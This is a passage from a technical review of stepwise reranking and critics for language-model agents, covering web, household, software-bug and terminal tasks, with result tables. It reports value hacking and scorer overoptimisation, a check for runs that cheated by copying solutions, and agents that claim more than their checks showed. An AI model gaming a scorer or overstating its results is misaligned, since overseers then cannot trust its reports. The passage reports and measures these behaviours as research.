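The first term trains the scorer on promise and the second trains it on progress, with β set to 1 in the experiments. Suppose the targets for two successive steps are 0.4 and 0.6. A scorer that outputs 0.5 and 0.7 is 0.1 too high both times but gets the increase of 0.2 right. A scorer that outputs 0.5 and 0.5 is also off by 0.1 each time, but it predicts no progress. The promise term penalises both scorers equally, while the progress term adds a penalty of 0.04 only to the second.

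This is similar to consistency in Rohatgi and colleagues' proof, where an error that multiplies all later scores by the same factor cancels out, but errors that vary from step to step accumulate.

Xi and colleagues justify the progress term with a web agent that has to leave a page to log in before it can post a comment. An accurate Q would already rate going to the login page highly, even though it seems to take the agent away from its goal, because the agent can't succeed without logging in. Promise and progress also rank candidates in the same state in the same order, because those candidates all share the same previous step. The progress term can therefore improve the training of the scorer, but it doesn't give the agent a new criterion for choosing. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, removing the term lowered performance with every selection method.

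The targets come from 16 ordinary runs per task, sampled once from a fixed policy. For every step except the last, Xi and colleagues calculate how much the scorer's estimate changed and add up the changes that follow:

δ_t = r_t + γM_t − M_(t−1)

Q̂_t = M_(t−1) + δ_t + γλδ_(t+1) + (γλ)²δ_(t+2) + …

With λ close to 1, the target depends mostly on how the run ended, while a smaller λ gives more weight to the scorer's estimates just after the action. The experiments use λ = 0.95. The last step's target is the actual result of the run.

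This method needs fewer samples than finishing the task repeatedly from every step. On WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products, its scorer reached 76.0% success, compared with 70.5% for a scorer trained on repeated completions, which used 1.9 times as many tokens. But the repeated-completion method labeled an action "good" if any of 16 completions succeeded, so an action that leads to success only 10% of the time would still be labeled "good" 81% of the time. Some of the new scorer's advantage may come from avoiding that rule.

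### Choosing steps or choosing whole runs

Xi and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several of the best partial runs at each step and so requires several copies of the environment. If it kept only one, it would be the same as stepwise reranking, which they didn't test on its own.

They compared beam search with whole-run selection using the same scorer. The table groups the results by the number of actions sampled at each step. A 4×4 beam keeps four partial runs and tries four actions from each, so it samples as many actions per step as 16 separate runs. WebShop allows at most 6 rounds per run, and BabyAI, a grid world with keys and doors, allows 20. The BabyAI figures are average rewards, and the others are percentages of tasks solved.

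| Task | 16 whole runs | 4×4 beam | 64 whole runs | 8×8 beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 69.0 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 91.4 | 89.6 | 94.4 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | 72.4 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 73.4 |

On WebShop, choosing at every step and choosing among finished runs both did far better than the policy alone, which succeeded 46% of the time. But choosing at every step beat choosing among finished runs only on WebShop, which has the shorter runs of the two agent tasks. If stepwise selection worked mainly by preventing drift, we would expect it to have the advantage on the task with longer runs instead. However, the differences between the two methods are small for test sets of 100 and 90 tasks, and the two environments differ in much more than length.

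Lin and colleagues found the opposite. They compared QLASS, which chooses between two candidates at each step, with selecting one of six complete runs under the same search budget. QLASS's average reward was 2.4 points higher on WebShop, where expert runs average about 5 turns. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments with expert runs of about 14 turns, it was 5.1 points higher on familiar cases and 8.8 higher on unfamiliar ones. On ALFWorld, where expert runs take about 10 turns, it was 15.8 points higher on familiar cases and 13.4 higher on unfamiliar ones. QLASS also used fewer tokens. It reached 70.3 on WebShop with 240,000 tokens, while whole-run selection reached 68.4 with 400,000.

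The use of true rewards complicates this comparison, because an agent in real use wouldn't have them. The published algorithm for QLASS can produce several guided runs and keep the one with the highest true reward, and the whole-run baseline selects its best run the same way. The baseline is also surprisingly weak on ALFWorld, where the best of six runs averaged 62.1 on familiar tasks, compared with 60.0 for a single run of the cloned policy. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed more than 99% of the time. The policy seems to fail in the same way on every attempt, or to do much worse when sampling than when it takes its most likely action.

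Changing a single step can matter most when an agent is stuck repeating itself. In one ALFWorld example, the cloned policy kept opening and closing a fridge until it ran out of steps. The QLASS scorer gave "close fridge" a value of only 0.10 and scored "cool lettuce with fridge" much higher, and taking that action led to success. Reranking broke the chain of errors here, but Lin and colleagues picked the example and don't report how common such loops were with and without the scorer.

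Weak policies gained much more. When Lin and colleagues cloned the WebShop policy from 1,000 demonstrations instead of 1,938, its average reward fell from 63.1 to 21.7. Whole-run selection raised it to 47.1 and QLASS raised it to 67.3, close to the 70.3 that QLASS achieved with all the demonstrations. The weaker policy still sampled good actions, but seldom enough of them in one run. On WebShop, all the sampling methods used GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase the task description and make the candidates more varied.

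### Higher scores, fewer successes

If a scorer is imperfect, searching harder for high scores eventually favours actions that it overrates. Choudhury measured this during policy training, with a scorer trained on 10,000 runs. After about 400 training steps, the policy's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, while its average score on validation data kept rising. Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began exploiting their errors, but all their scores rose together. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of the same problem for process reward models in general, and inflated values also appear in software engineering.

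Reranking optimizes against the scorer less strongly than training does, because the number of candidates limits how much reranking can raise an action's probability, while training can keep raising it. With up to 32 candidates, Choudhury found large gains for the early policies but only small ones for the later policies. The later policies had less room to improve, but Choudhury thinks that actions overrated by the scorer also limited the gains.

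In Xi and colleagues' beam searches, larger budgets sometimes hurt performance badly. The table shows success on WebShop, in percent. The outcome scorer learned to rate whole runs, and the value scorer gave every step the reward of its run.

| Policy and scorer | 2×2 beam | 4×4 beam | 8×8 beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, outcome scorer | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value scorer | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
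| Qwen2.5-0.5B, promise and progress | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, outcome scorer | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, value scorer | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, promise and progress | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

The smaller policy succeeded 30.5% of the time on its own, so the largest search with an outcome scorer cut its success by almost three quarters. That scorer was trained on finished runs but had to score unfinished ones, which may explain why it did so badly. A larger search also makes rare scoring errors more likely to affect which candidate is chosen. If a scorer wildly overrates one candidate in 20, the chance that a set contains such a candidate rises from 19% with four candidates to 96% with 64.

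On WebShop, results with the scorer trained for promise and progress kept improving up to the largest budget tested, but WebShop runs are short. On BabyAI, with the larger policy, results rose from 84.4 to 89.6 and then only to 89.8 as the budget grew.

To address this, Choudhury retrained the scorer on the new policy's runs, which let the policy improve for three rounds before it levelled off. Reranking also changes which states the agent reaches, but none of these four studies retrained a scorer on the reranked agent's runs. The only change Choudhury's loop would need is for the reranked agent to collect the runs in step 1.

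## Software engineering with a critic trained on the agent's own runs

Choudhury trained a scorer on runs of the agent it would later guide, using household tasks of at most 30 actions. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues tried the same idea on real software bugs, with larger models and 80,000 runs (*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, 2025). They used one scorer, which they call a critic, for both stepwise reranking and whole-run selection, and checked how its scores changed once reranking chose the actions.

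The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives a bug report or feature request, along with the code as it stood before the fix, and succeeds if its changes pass tests that it never sees. It works inside a *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs.

### Why a container is hard to rewind

Tree search has to return to an earlier state and try a different action. Zainullina and colleagues call an environment *non-serializable* if there is no way to save its state at an arbitrary step and restore it later, and if each action changes that state in place. An agent in such an environment can't return to an earlier state, so it can't use tree search.

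Running programs are harder to save than files. For example, an agent may start a background web server whose worker processes share memory and exchange messages. The Linux tool CRIU can save running processes, but it doesn't reliably preserve shared memory or the channels between them, and restored processes can lose their links to the processes that started them. Another option is to repeat all the agent's actions in a fresh container. This is slow if they include compiling code or running tests, and it may produce a different state because timing, the clock and outside systems vary.

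Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that restoring only the files creates a mismatch between them and running processes. If a Python session has loaded an edited module and the file is then restored to the original, the session still runs the edited version. The agent may then see a test pass on code that is no longer on disk. Some tree-search systems that restore only files still fix more bugs, but Zainullina and colleagues expect this approach to fail on problems that depend on timing or outside systems.

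They therefore studied reranking and whole-run selection, neither of which requires returning to an earlier state. That limitation has since eased. Dong and colleagues' system saves files and processes together and stores only what changed since the last save. On SWE-bench tasks, saving took about 11 milliseconds, short enough to finish while the model generates its next action, and going back took about 2 milliseconds. Copying the files and replaying the actions took 14.2 seconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) and *Planarian* (2026) present other ways to copy a running container. Backtracking is therefore becoming practical for coding agents, although restoring a container cannot undo effects outside it, such as a sent email or a published package.

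The agent still needs a way to choose which step to go back to. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) resumed earlier bug-fixing runs from intermediate steps. On 50 problems, resuming from random steps solved 56%, and letting a language model pick the steps solved 54% at more than twice the cost. The paper's own rule, which favours steps with rarely explored files and long deliberation, solved 60%. Each problem accounts for two percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance.

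### A critic trained on 80,000 runs

Zainullina and colleagues collected 6,500 issues from 2,500 Python repositories, leaving out the test problems. They started with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and repeated the following loop.

1. Let the current policy attempt every issue.
2. Run the tests and label each run 1 if it solved the issue and 0 if it didn't. Record which version of the policy produced it.
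3. Fine-tune the policy on a selection of the successful runs so far.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

The critic is a separate model, built from Llama 3.1 70B, that estimates the action-value Q at the end of each of the agent's turns. Its training data includes failed runs and therefore covers the states that follow a wrong edit or a misread error message.

The runs came from several versions of the policy, and Q depends on which version acts afterwards. For example, an early version might fix a bug 10% of the time after opening the right file, and the final version 40%. A critic that couldn't tell them apart would learn a value in between. Zainullina and colleagues therefore included the policy version's name in the critic's prompt. When they used the critic with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had produced none of the training runs, they gave the critic a name it had never seen.

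### How far to trust the final result

The simplest training target for a step is the final result of its run, called the *Monte Carlo* target. It is correct on average but noisy, since a good step in a failed run still gets a 0. *Temporal-difference* learning instead uses the critic's current estimate for the next step, which is less noisy but passes on the critic's own errors.

TD(λ) blends the two. The last step's target is the result of the run, and the targets for earlier steps follow by working backwards:

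G_t = γ[(1 − λ)·Q̂_(t+1) + λ·G_(t+1)]

Here Q̂_(t+1) is the critic's current estimate for the next step, G_(t+1) is the next step's target, and γ is the discount. Setting λ to 1 gives the Monte Carlo target, and 0 gives temporal-difference learning. The table shows the undiscounted targets (γ = 1) for an invented six-step run that fails because of a bad edit at step 6.

| Step | Critic's current estimate | Target, λ = 1 | Target, λ = 0.7 | Target, λ = 0 |
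|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 0.7, most of the blame for a failure is assigned to the steps just before it, and little to step 1. Reranking worked best with this value, better than with either extreme. For a step ten steps before the end, the final result makes up about 3% of the target, compared with 60% at the λ = 0.95 that Xi and colleagues used. The result still affects the targets for early steps, but mostly through the critic's estimates for the steps in between, which take time to settle during training.

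With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, five extra steps would cut the value of a certain success from 1 to 0.77, so the critic would favour shortcuts. Zainullina and colleagues found that as γ approached 1, the agent succeeded more often and its runs became longer. On reading the runs, they saw that it was less likely to skip steps such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix. These steps could also help the agent recover from mistakes, since failing tests often exposed those that software agents had overlooked in Rahman and colleagues' data.

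### Results on 50 problems

Most of the experiments used 50 randomly chosen problems. If the agent stopped without submitting a solution, usually because its history no longer fit in the model's context window, it restarted from scratch, up to ten times. The Qwen-based agent needed 1.65 extra attempts per problem on average, so even the "alone" row below includes restarts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with standard errors where Zainullina and colleagues give them.

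| Method | Qwen-based agent | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 22.8 ± 1.05 | 22.0 ± 1.54 |
| Reranking, 4 candidates | 32.4 ± 0.89 | 29.2 ± 1.62 |
| Whole-run selection, 5 runs | 32.3 ± 0.06 | 34.0 |
| Whole-run selection, 10 runs | 37.6 ± 0.04 | – |
| Both, 5 runs | 40.0 ± 0.06 | 40.0 |
| Both, 10 runs | 44.1 ± 0.05 | – |

Reranking raised the Qwen-based agent's success rate by 9.6 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 12) and GPT-4o's by 7.2 points (about 3 to 12). These intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs on the same 50 problems. A different choice of problems could shift the success rates by several more points.

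The small error margins for whole-run selection are misleading. The unrounded figure for five runs is 32.27%, but an average of ten results on 50 problems is always a multiple of 0.2 percentage points. The figure must come from many more than ten draws, probably repeated selections from a shared pool of runs, which are not independent experiments.

For the Qwen-based agent, reranking four candidates at each step did as well as selecting from five complete runs. It should also require less compute for the policy, because most of an agent's compute goes to processing its long history, and reranking mainly adds output. But the critic, which is about as large as the policy, also has to process that history.

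Larger critics improved the agent more than smaller ones. Without restarts, the Qwen-based agent solved 16.2% of the problems without a critic, 20 to 21% with critics of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 26.8% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama critic. With a critic built from Qwen2.5-72B, it solved only 22.8%, but Zainullina and colleagues had tuned the training settings for the Llama model.

The gain with GPT-4o shows that the critic was useful for a policy whose runs it wasn't trained on, though it was less informative for that policy. Its average score stayed flat through the middle of GPT-4o's successful runs, which suggests that it couldn't detect progress until late. Without restarts, reranking added 5.2 points for GPT-4o, about half of the 10.6 it added for the Qwen-based agent.

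The Qwen-based agent solved 40.8% of all 500 problems with eight candidates per step and selection from 15 runs. This was a record for open models at the time, but the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from reranking.

### Old models on an ageing benchmark

Both base models are now far behind Claude Opus 5, which solved 96.0% of SWE-bench Verified by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That leaves about 20 unsolved problems, so no reranking method could raise such a model's score on this benchmark by ten points.

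SWE-bench Verified itself also has problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions, in 59.4% of 138 audited problems that o3 didn't solve consistently. The recent models that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken as well.

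One of OpenAI's examples is among Zainullina and colleagues' 50 problems. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. A flaw like this makes the problem harder for every method, so it doesn't favour reranking, but memorised fixes might. If Llama 3.1 was trained on some of the original fixes, the critic could recognise them among the candidates, and that advantage would disappear on new bugs. OpenAI's check covered only newer models, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

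### No gain beyond eight candidates

In a separate test with λ = 0.8, success rose as the number of candidates increased to eight and then levelled off. Zainullina and colleagues say it levelled off because the critic could no longer tell the better candidates apart, but blind spots would also produce a plateau.

Results at different sampling temperatures, which control how varied the candidates are, give some support to their explanation. Higher temperatures helped when there were few candidates but made little difference when there were many, as long as the temperature wasn't very low. If a lack of good candidates were the main limit, more variety should have kept helping. A more decisive test would be to have the base policy finish the run from every candidate and check whether any did better than the one the critic chose.

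Zainullina and colleagues tested whole-run selection with the λ = 0.7 critic, and performance did not plateau up to the largest number of runs they tried. Selecting among finished runs is easier for a critic than reranking steps, since a finished run usually contains the final edit and often test results.

### Higher scores on runs that fail

Zainullina and colleagues plotted the critic's average score over the course of successful and failed runs. Successful runs scored slightly higher from the first step, so the critic could partly estimate a problem's difficulty from its description. Its confidence increased as the runs progressed.

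Reranking raised the critic's average score for failed runs. Zainullina and colleagues call this *value hacking*, because the agent finds actions that the critic rates highly but that don't lead to success. Choudhury had seen scores and success diverge while training a policy against a scorer, but here the policy was fixed and the scores of failed runs rose just from choosing among a few samples.

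The critic's highest score would be somewhat inflated even in familiar states. If four candidates are equally good and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.10 too high on average, or about 0.14 with eight candidates. The inflation can be worse in states that were rare in the training runs.

But failed runs could also score higher with an accurate critic, because reranking may lead the agent to make several good decisions before it fails, and those should score highly. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by handing control back to the base policy at random steps of reranked runs. If the critic is accurate, the base policy should succeed from about 60% of the steps that score 0.6. A lower rate would confirm value hacking, and a shortfall that grew later in the run would suggest that the critic was scoring states increasingly unlike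 its training data.

Zainullina and colleagues recommend retraining the critic over several rounds on the misleading runs that reranking finds. This is like training a policy on expert corrections, except that test results replace the expert. The prompt includes policy names, so these runs could easily be added under a separate name for the reranked agent. The critic would then learn what the reranked agent can achieve from each state, not just what the base policy can. Zainullina and colleagues expect a critic trained this way to benefit from more than eight candidates, but they didn't test this.

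### When the plain agent gets more attempts

They also counted how often at least one of several runs solved a problem. The table gives these percentages for the Qwen-based agent, with and without restarts after runs that ended without a submission.

| Runs | Plain, no restarts | Reranked, no restarts | Gap | Plain, restarts | Reranked, restarts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 26.8 | 10.6 | 22.8 | 32.4 | 9.6 |
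| 5 | 33.6 | 46.4 | 12.8 | 41.8 | 51.2 | 9.4 |
| 15 | 44.0 | 60.0 | 16.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 8.0 |

With restarts, the gap narrows slightly with more runs. Zainullina and colleagues suggest that reranking and repeated attempts may eventually find the same solutions. If so, reranking makes the agent more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but doesn't enable it to solve new ones.

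Without restarts the gap widens, which fits the same explanation. Suppose the plain agent solves a problem in 5% of its runs and the reranked agent in 15%. The gap between their chances of solving it at least once is 10 points with one run, 38 points with 15 runs and about 5 points with 60, so it grows before it shrinks. Restarts act as extra attempts, so the right-hand columns may show a later part of the same curve. The gaps at 15 runs are only eight and four problems, too few to establish a trend.

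The restarts provide the study's closest evidence on drift. Zainullina and colleagues observed that agents often ran out of room after making an unrecoverable mistake partway through, and a restart abandons such a run. Restarts added 5.6 points to the reranked agent and 6.6 to the plain one. They would have added little to the reranked agent if reranking prevented most of these mistakes, which suggests that many reranked runs still contained them. But the standard error on the difference between the two gains is about 2 points, so reranking could also have reduced these mistakes substantially.

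With reranking, the agent solved some problems that the plain agent had failed in all 15 of its runs. Reranking may have steered the agent away from a mistake it consistently makes, but the plain agent might also have solved these problems with more attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails 15 times in a row 46% of the time.

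## Terminal tasks with a stronger model choosing each action

Bhandari and colleagues used an off-the-shelf language model, the *selector*, to choose each action from a list without training it, whereas Zainullina and colleagues trained their critic on 80,000 runs. They tested the selector on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as setting up a web server or writing a C program that behaves exactly like an existing compiled program. Automatic tests check the result.

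The two policies were K2-Horizon, a 375-billion-parameter model from the institute where Bhandari and colleagues work, and Qwen3.6, which has 35 billion parameters. The selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, solve more of these tasks on their own than either policy does. At each turn, the selector is asked to pick the candidate, out of N, that is most likely to make real progress. A candidate can chain several commands, and the selector sees only those commands, not the policy's reasoning.

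Each setting in the table covers four attempts at every task, or 356 runs. The last column compares the total number of tokens that the policy and selector write with the number that the policy writes alone.

| Policy | Selector | N | Solved | Turns per run | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | None | 1 | 73.3% | 69.5 | 1.0× |
| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 78.1% | 41.0 | 3.6× |
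| K2-Horizon | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 77.2% | 33.9 | 5.6× |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek | 4 | 77.8% | 41.2 | 3.9× |
| K2-Horizon | DeepSeek | 8 | 76.1% | 36.8 | 6.3× |
| Qwen3.6 | None | 1 | 47.5% | 64.9 | 1.0× |
| Qwen3.6 | Kimi-K3 | 4 | 53.1% | 40.5 | 5.2× |
| Qwen3.6 | Kimi-K3 | 8 | 58.1% | 34.0 | 8.2× |
| Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek | 4 | 52.5% | 40.4 | 5.7× |
| Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek | 8 | 52.2% | 34.3 | 8.7× |

Averaged over the two selectors, K2-Horizon's success rate rose from 73.3% with one candidate to 77.9% with four and 76.7% with eight. Qwen3.6's rose from 47.5% to 52.8% with four and 55.2% with eight. Two candidates did no better than one, and going from four to eight helped only when Kimi-K3 chose Qwen3.6's actions.

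K2-Horizon's gain could be partly luck. In a test of similar size, Kang and colleagues found margins of error of about 5 to 6 points on gains like these. All four reranked settings beat K2-Horizon alone, but they are all compared with the same 356 baseline runs, so an unlucky baseline would inflate all four gains. Qwen3.6's best gain, 10.7 points, is well outside that margin of error.

Cheating doesn't explain the gains. Bhandari and colleagues had a language model search the successful runs for shortcuts, such as copying a published solution. It flagged 17 of 2,300 runs, at about the same rate with and without reranking.

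### How the failures changed

The next table shows how the runs ended, in percent, averaged over the two selectors.

| Policy | N | Solved | Wrong submission | Out of context | Out of time | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3 | 20.2 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9 | 19.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7 | 20.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5 | 44.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
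| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8 | 38.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2 | 34.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

With four candidates, K2-Horizon gained 4.6 points. Of these, 3.1 came from fewer runs running out of context, which usually means the history grew too long for the model to read. Another 1.2 came from fewer system errors, such as sandbox crashes, which may be unrelated to the agent's decisions. Excluding runs with system errors, the gain is 3.7 points with four candidates and 2.3 with eight. K2-Horizon submitted wrong solutions about as often as before.

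Qwen3.6 instead improved by submitting far fewer wrong solutions. It ran out of context about as often as before. It ran out of time more often, because reranking made each turn slower and every run had the same eight-hour limit. A longer limit might have increased its gain.

### Breaking loops

To see what had changed within the runs, Bhandari and colleagues took 36 tasks that K2-Horizon had failed at least once. They had a language model check 360 runs, one per task from each setting, for 28 kinds of bad behaviour. They didn't tell the model which runs had passed the tests. The table shows the approximate percentage of runs with five of these behaviours. Looping means repeating the same failed action at least three times without changing strategy.

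| Behaviour | K2-Horizon, N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | Qwen3.6, N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 24 | 10 | 8 | 42 | 26 | 24 |
| Retrying without diagnosing the error | 17 | 6 | 6 | 44 | 22 | 22 |
| Relying on tests that cannot fail | 18 | 18 | 23 | 58 | 44 | 41 |
| Leaving requirements untested | 21 | 17 | 19 | 68 | 56 | 49 |
| Claiming more than the checks showed | 28 | 31 | 30 | 69 | 56 | 50 |

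Looping fell by 14 to 18 points and undiagnosed retries by 11 to 22. Both behaviours are small-scale compounding error, because one failed command leads to another, so their decline is better evidence of less drift than a higher success rate is.

One task was to repair a compiler for the OCaml language. Qwen3.6 alone failed three times out of four, after 219 to 316 turns spent largely rereading the same source files. In the reranked run, a compile command failed with a "not found" error although the file existed. Five of the eight candidates for a later turn ran the same command again. Kimi-K3 picked one that checked the file's permissions and tried a simpler command. The simpler command also failed, but the check showed that the file was executable. Two turns later the agent found another way to run the compiler, and it went on to pass. The history had made the policy likely to repeat its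 mistake, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, but the policy still produced some better candidates.

The last three rows of the table describe an agent that doesn't notice a mistake it has already made. Qwen3.6 improved on all three and submitted fewer wrong solutions. K2-Horizon barely changed on them, and its rate of wrong submissions stayed about the same. Reranking seems to have stopped K2-Horizon from getting stuck after visible errors, but not from building on errors it didn't notice.

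The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had also chosen the actions in half of the reranked runs, so it might be biased toward its own choices. Picking tasks that K2-Horizon had failed also makes its baseline look worse than usual. But the choice of tasks didn't depend on Qwen3.6's results, and Qwen3.6's looping fell at least as much as K2-Horizon's.

The prompt also instructed the selector to penalise candidates that repeat something that already failed. A simple rule against repeated commands might have part of the same effect without a second model. For K2-Horizon, the selectors didn't reject repeated commands significantly more often than a random choice from the same candidates would have. Its runs may loop less mainly because earlier choices kept it out of situations where it tends to loop.

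Even failed runs looped less with reranking. Among K2-Horizon's failures, the share that kept rerunning a failed command fell from 33% to 10%. The average number of bad behaviours fell from 3.9 to 2.7 for K2-Horizon and from 8.9 to 6.8 for Qwen3.6. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that reranked agents more often fail because they can't solve the task than because they get stuck. But reranking also changes which runs fail. If it rescues the runs that would have got stuck, the remaining failures will loop less even if reranking didn't change how they behaved.

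### Half as many decisions

Reranking might also reduce accumulated errors by making runs shorter, even if the agent got no better at choosing actions or recovering from mistakes. With Kimi-K3 choosing among eight candidates, K2-Horizon's average run fell from 69.5 turns to 33.9. If each turn had a 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of a run without mistakes would rise from 50% to 71%, and the quadratic bound from the first section would fall by about three quarters.

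Few of the 36 saved turns came from eliminating runs that ran out of context. One such run lasted 170 turns. If that was typical, eliminating nearly all of them would save at most about 7 turns.

Compared with a random choice from the same candidates, the selectors favoured editing files, installing packages and running tests over reading files. By turn 47 of the C program task, K2-Horizon had worked out what the compiled program did, but six of its eight candidate actions continued the analysis. Kimi-K3 chose the one that started writing the program, and the run passed after 84 turns. In four runs on its own, K2-Horizon never wrote the required file. Here reranking mainly stopped the agent from putting off the work.

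The selectors also favoured longer actions that chain several commands. Combining two commands into one turn halves the number of turns, but the agent can still make a mistake in either command, and it can't read the first command's output before committing to the second.

This preference can also cause mistakes. In one task, the agent had to merge data from three files and label each value `source_a`, `source_b` or `source_c`. Five of the eight candidates wrote a script with the right labels but didn't run it. Kimi-K3 chose a candidate that used the labels `a`, `b` and `c`, because that candidate wrote and ran its script in one step. The agent later checked its output against the same wrong labels, which is partly why Kimi-K3 missed the error and chose to submit the result. Qwen3.6 on its own had solved this task four times out of four.

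K2-Horizon submitted wrong solutions in 20.2% of runs when working alone and 20.9% when the stronger model chose each action from eight candidates, although the latter runs were half as long. If wrong solutions came mainly from small mistakes that accumulate turn by turn, the shorter runs should have produced fewer of them. A more likely cause is a misread requirement or a hard decision that occurs in short and long runs alike. Shorter runs did help K2-Horizon stay within its context window, which accounts for most of its gain.

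### What the extra tokens buy

Shorter runs also offset part of the extra token use. K2-Horizon would write eight times as many tokens with eight candidates per turn if runs stayed the same length. With Kimi-K3 choosing, it wrote 4.6 times as many, 334,000 per run instead of 72,000. Kimi-K3 wrote another 69,000 to make its choices, almost as many as K2-Horizon writes in a full run on its own.

These figures count only the tokens the models generate. The selector also reads the whole history at every turn, and tokens from a stronger model usually cost more. Bhandari and colleagues regard the method as closer to a thought experiment than a practical approach, and suggest reranking at only a few turns.

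*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) describes a way to choose those turns for coding agents. A 4-billion-parameter scorer rates the policy's first proposed action, and the agent executes it immediately if the score is high enough. Otherwise, the policy generates alternatives and the same scorer picks one. The method fails when the scorer rates a bad first action too highly, because the agent then executes it without the policy generating any alternatives.

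Kang and colleagues compared the compute used by reranking and whole-run selection, counting both input and output tokens. They tested TMAX-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters trained for terminal work, on 98 tasks from an easier benchmark called TerminalBench-Lite. Reranking with a specially trained scorer solved 57.1% of the tasks. Selecting the best of five complete runs solved the same share but used about three times as much compute. Combining the two methods by selecting from three reranked runs solved 66.3%.

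### Is the skill borrowed?

The gains may simply reflect that the selectors are better at these tasks than the policies. Bhandari and colleagues put Kimi-K3's own success rate at about 88% and give two figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 82% and 90%. The 90% comes from public results with a different harness (the program that passes commands and outputs between a model and the terminal). The researchers didn't test either selector alone in their own harness. But even 82% is higher than their best reranked result, 78.1%.

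Anyone who can run Kimi-K3 would probably do better to give it the task directly. Kimi-K3 wrote 98,000 tokens per run while choosing Qwen3.6's actions, and the pair solved 58.1% of the tasks. K2-Horizon alone solved 73.3% with 72,000 tokens.

A selector that can solve the task itself resembles the expert in DAgger, because it guides the agent in the states the agent reaches. But it can only choose among the agent's proposals, and the agent isn't trained on those choices, so the selector is needed at every step of every run. Using such a selector gives up one of the main advantages of reranking, which is not needing an expert.

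But the policy still has to propose good actions, and recognising a good action may be easier than thinking of one. Bhandari and colleagues didn't test a selector that was weaker than the policy or equally strong. Kang and colleagues tested an equally strong selector by letting models choose among their own candidates.

The table shows how often TMAX-9B succeeded on TerminalBench-Lite with different scorers, over three runs per task. In a list comparison, the scorer sees all the candidates and picks the best. In pairwise comparisons, it compares two at a time, and the candidate with the best record wins.

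| Scorer | 4 candidates | 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None (one action per turn) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| First candidate that is a valid command | – | 49.7% |
| TMAX-9B, whole list | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B, separate score for each | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B, pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements, pairs | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, whole list | 64.6% | 68.0% |

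When GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose among TMAX-9B's proposed actions, the score rose by 18 points. It rose by only one when TMAX-9B chose using the same method of comparison, so TMAX-9B often proposes good actions that it can't recognise. Pairwise comparisons helped TMAX-9B more, but they require 22 to 25 judgements per step if all eight candidates differ. The trained scorer did better still, but its extra skill also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, since it was trained on 117,000 of that model's judgements.

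Unaided self-selection raised TMAX-9B's success rate by 4.8 points, but the 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 10.2. The intervals for the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions also include zero. The combined results are stronger evidence of a real gain. Kang and colleagues tested pairwise self-selection in ten combinations of model and benchmark, and the success rate rose in nine and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 3 points. If self-selection had no effect, all nine changes would be increases only about once in 500 times.

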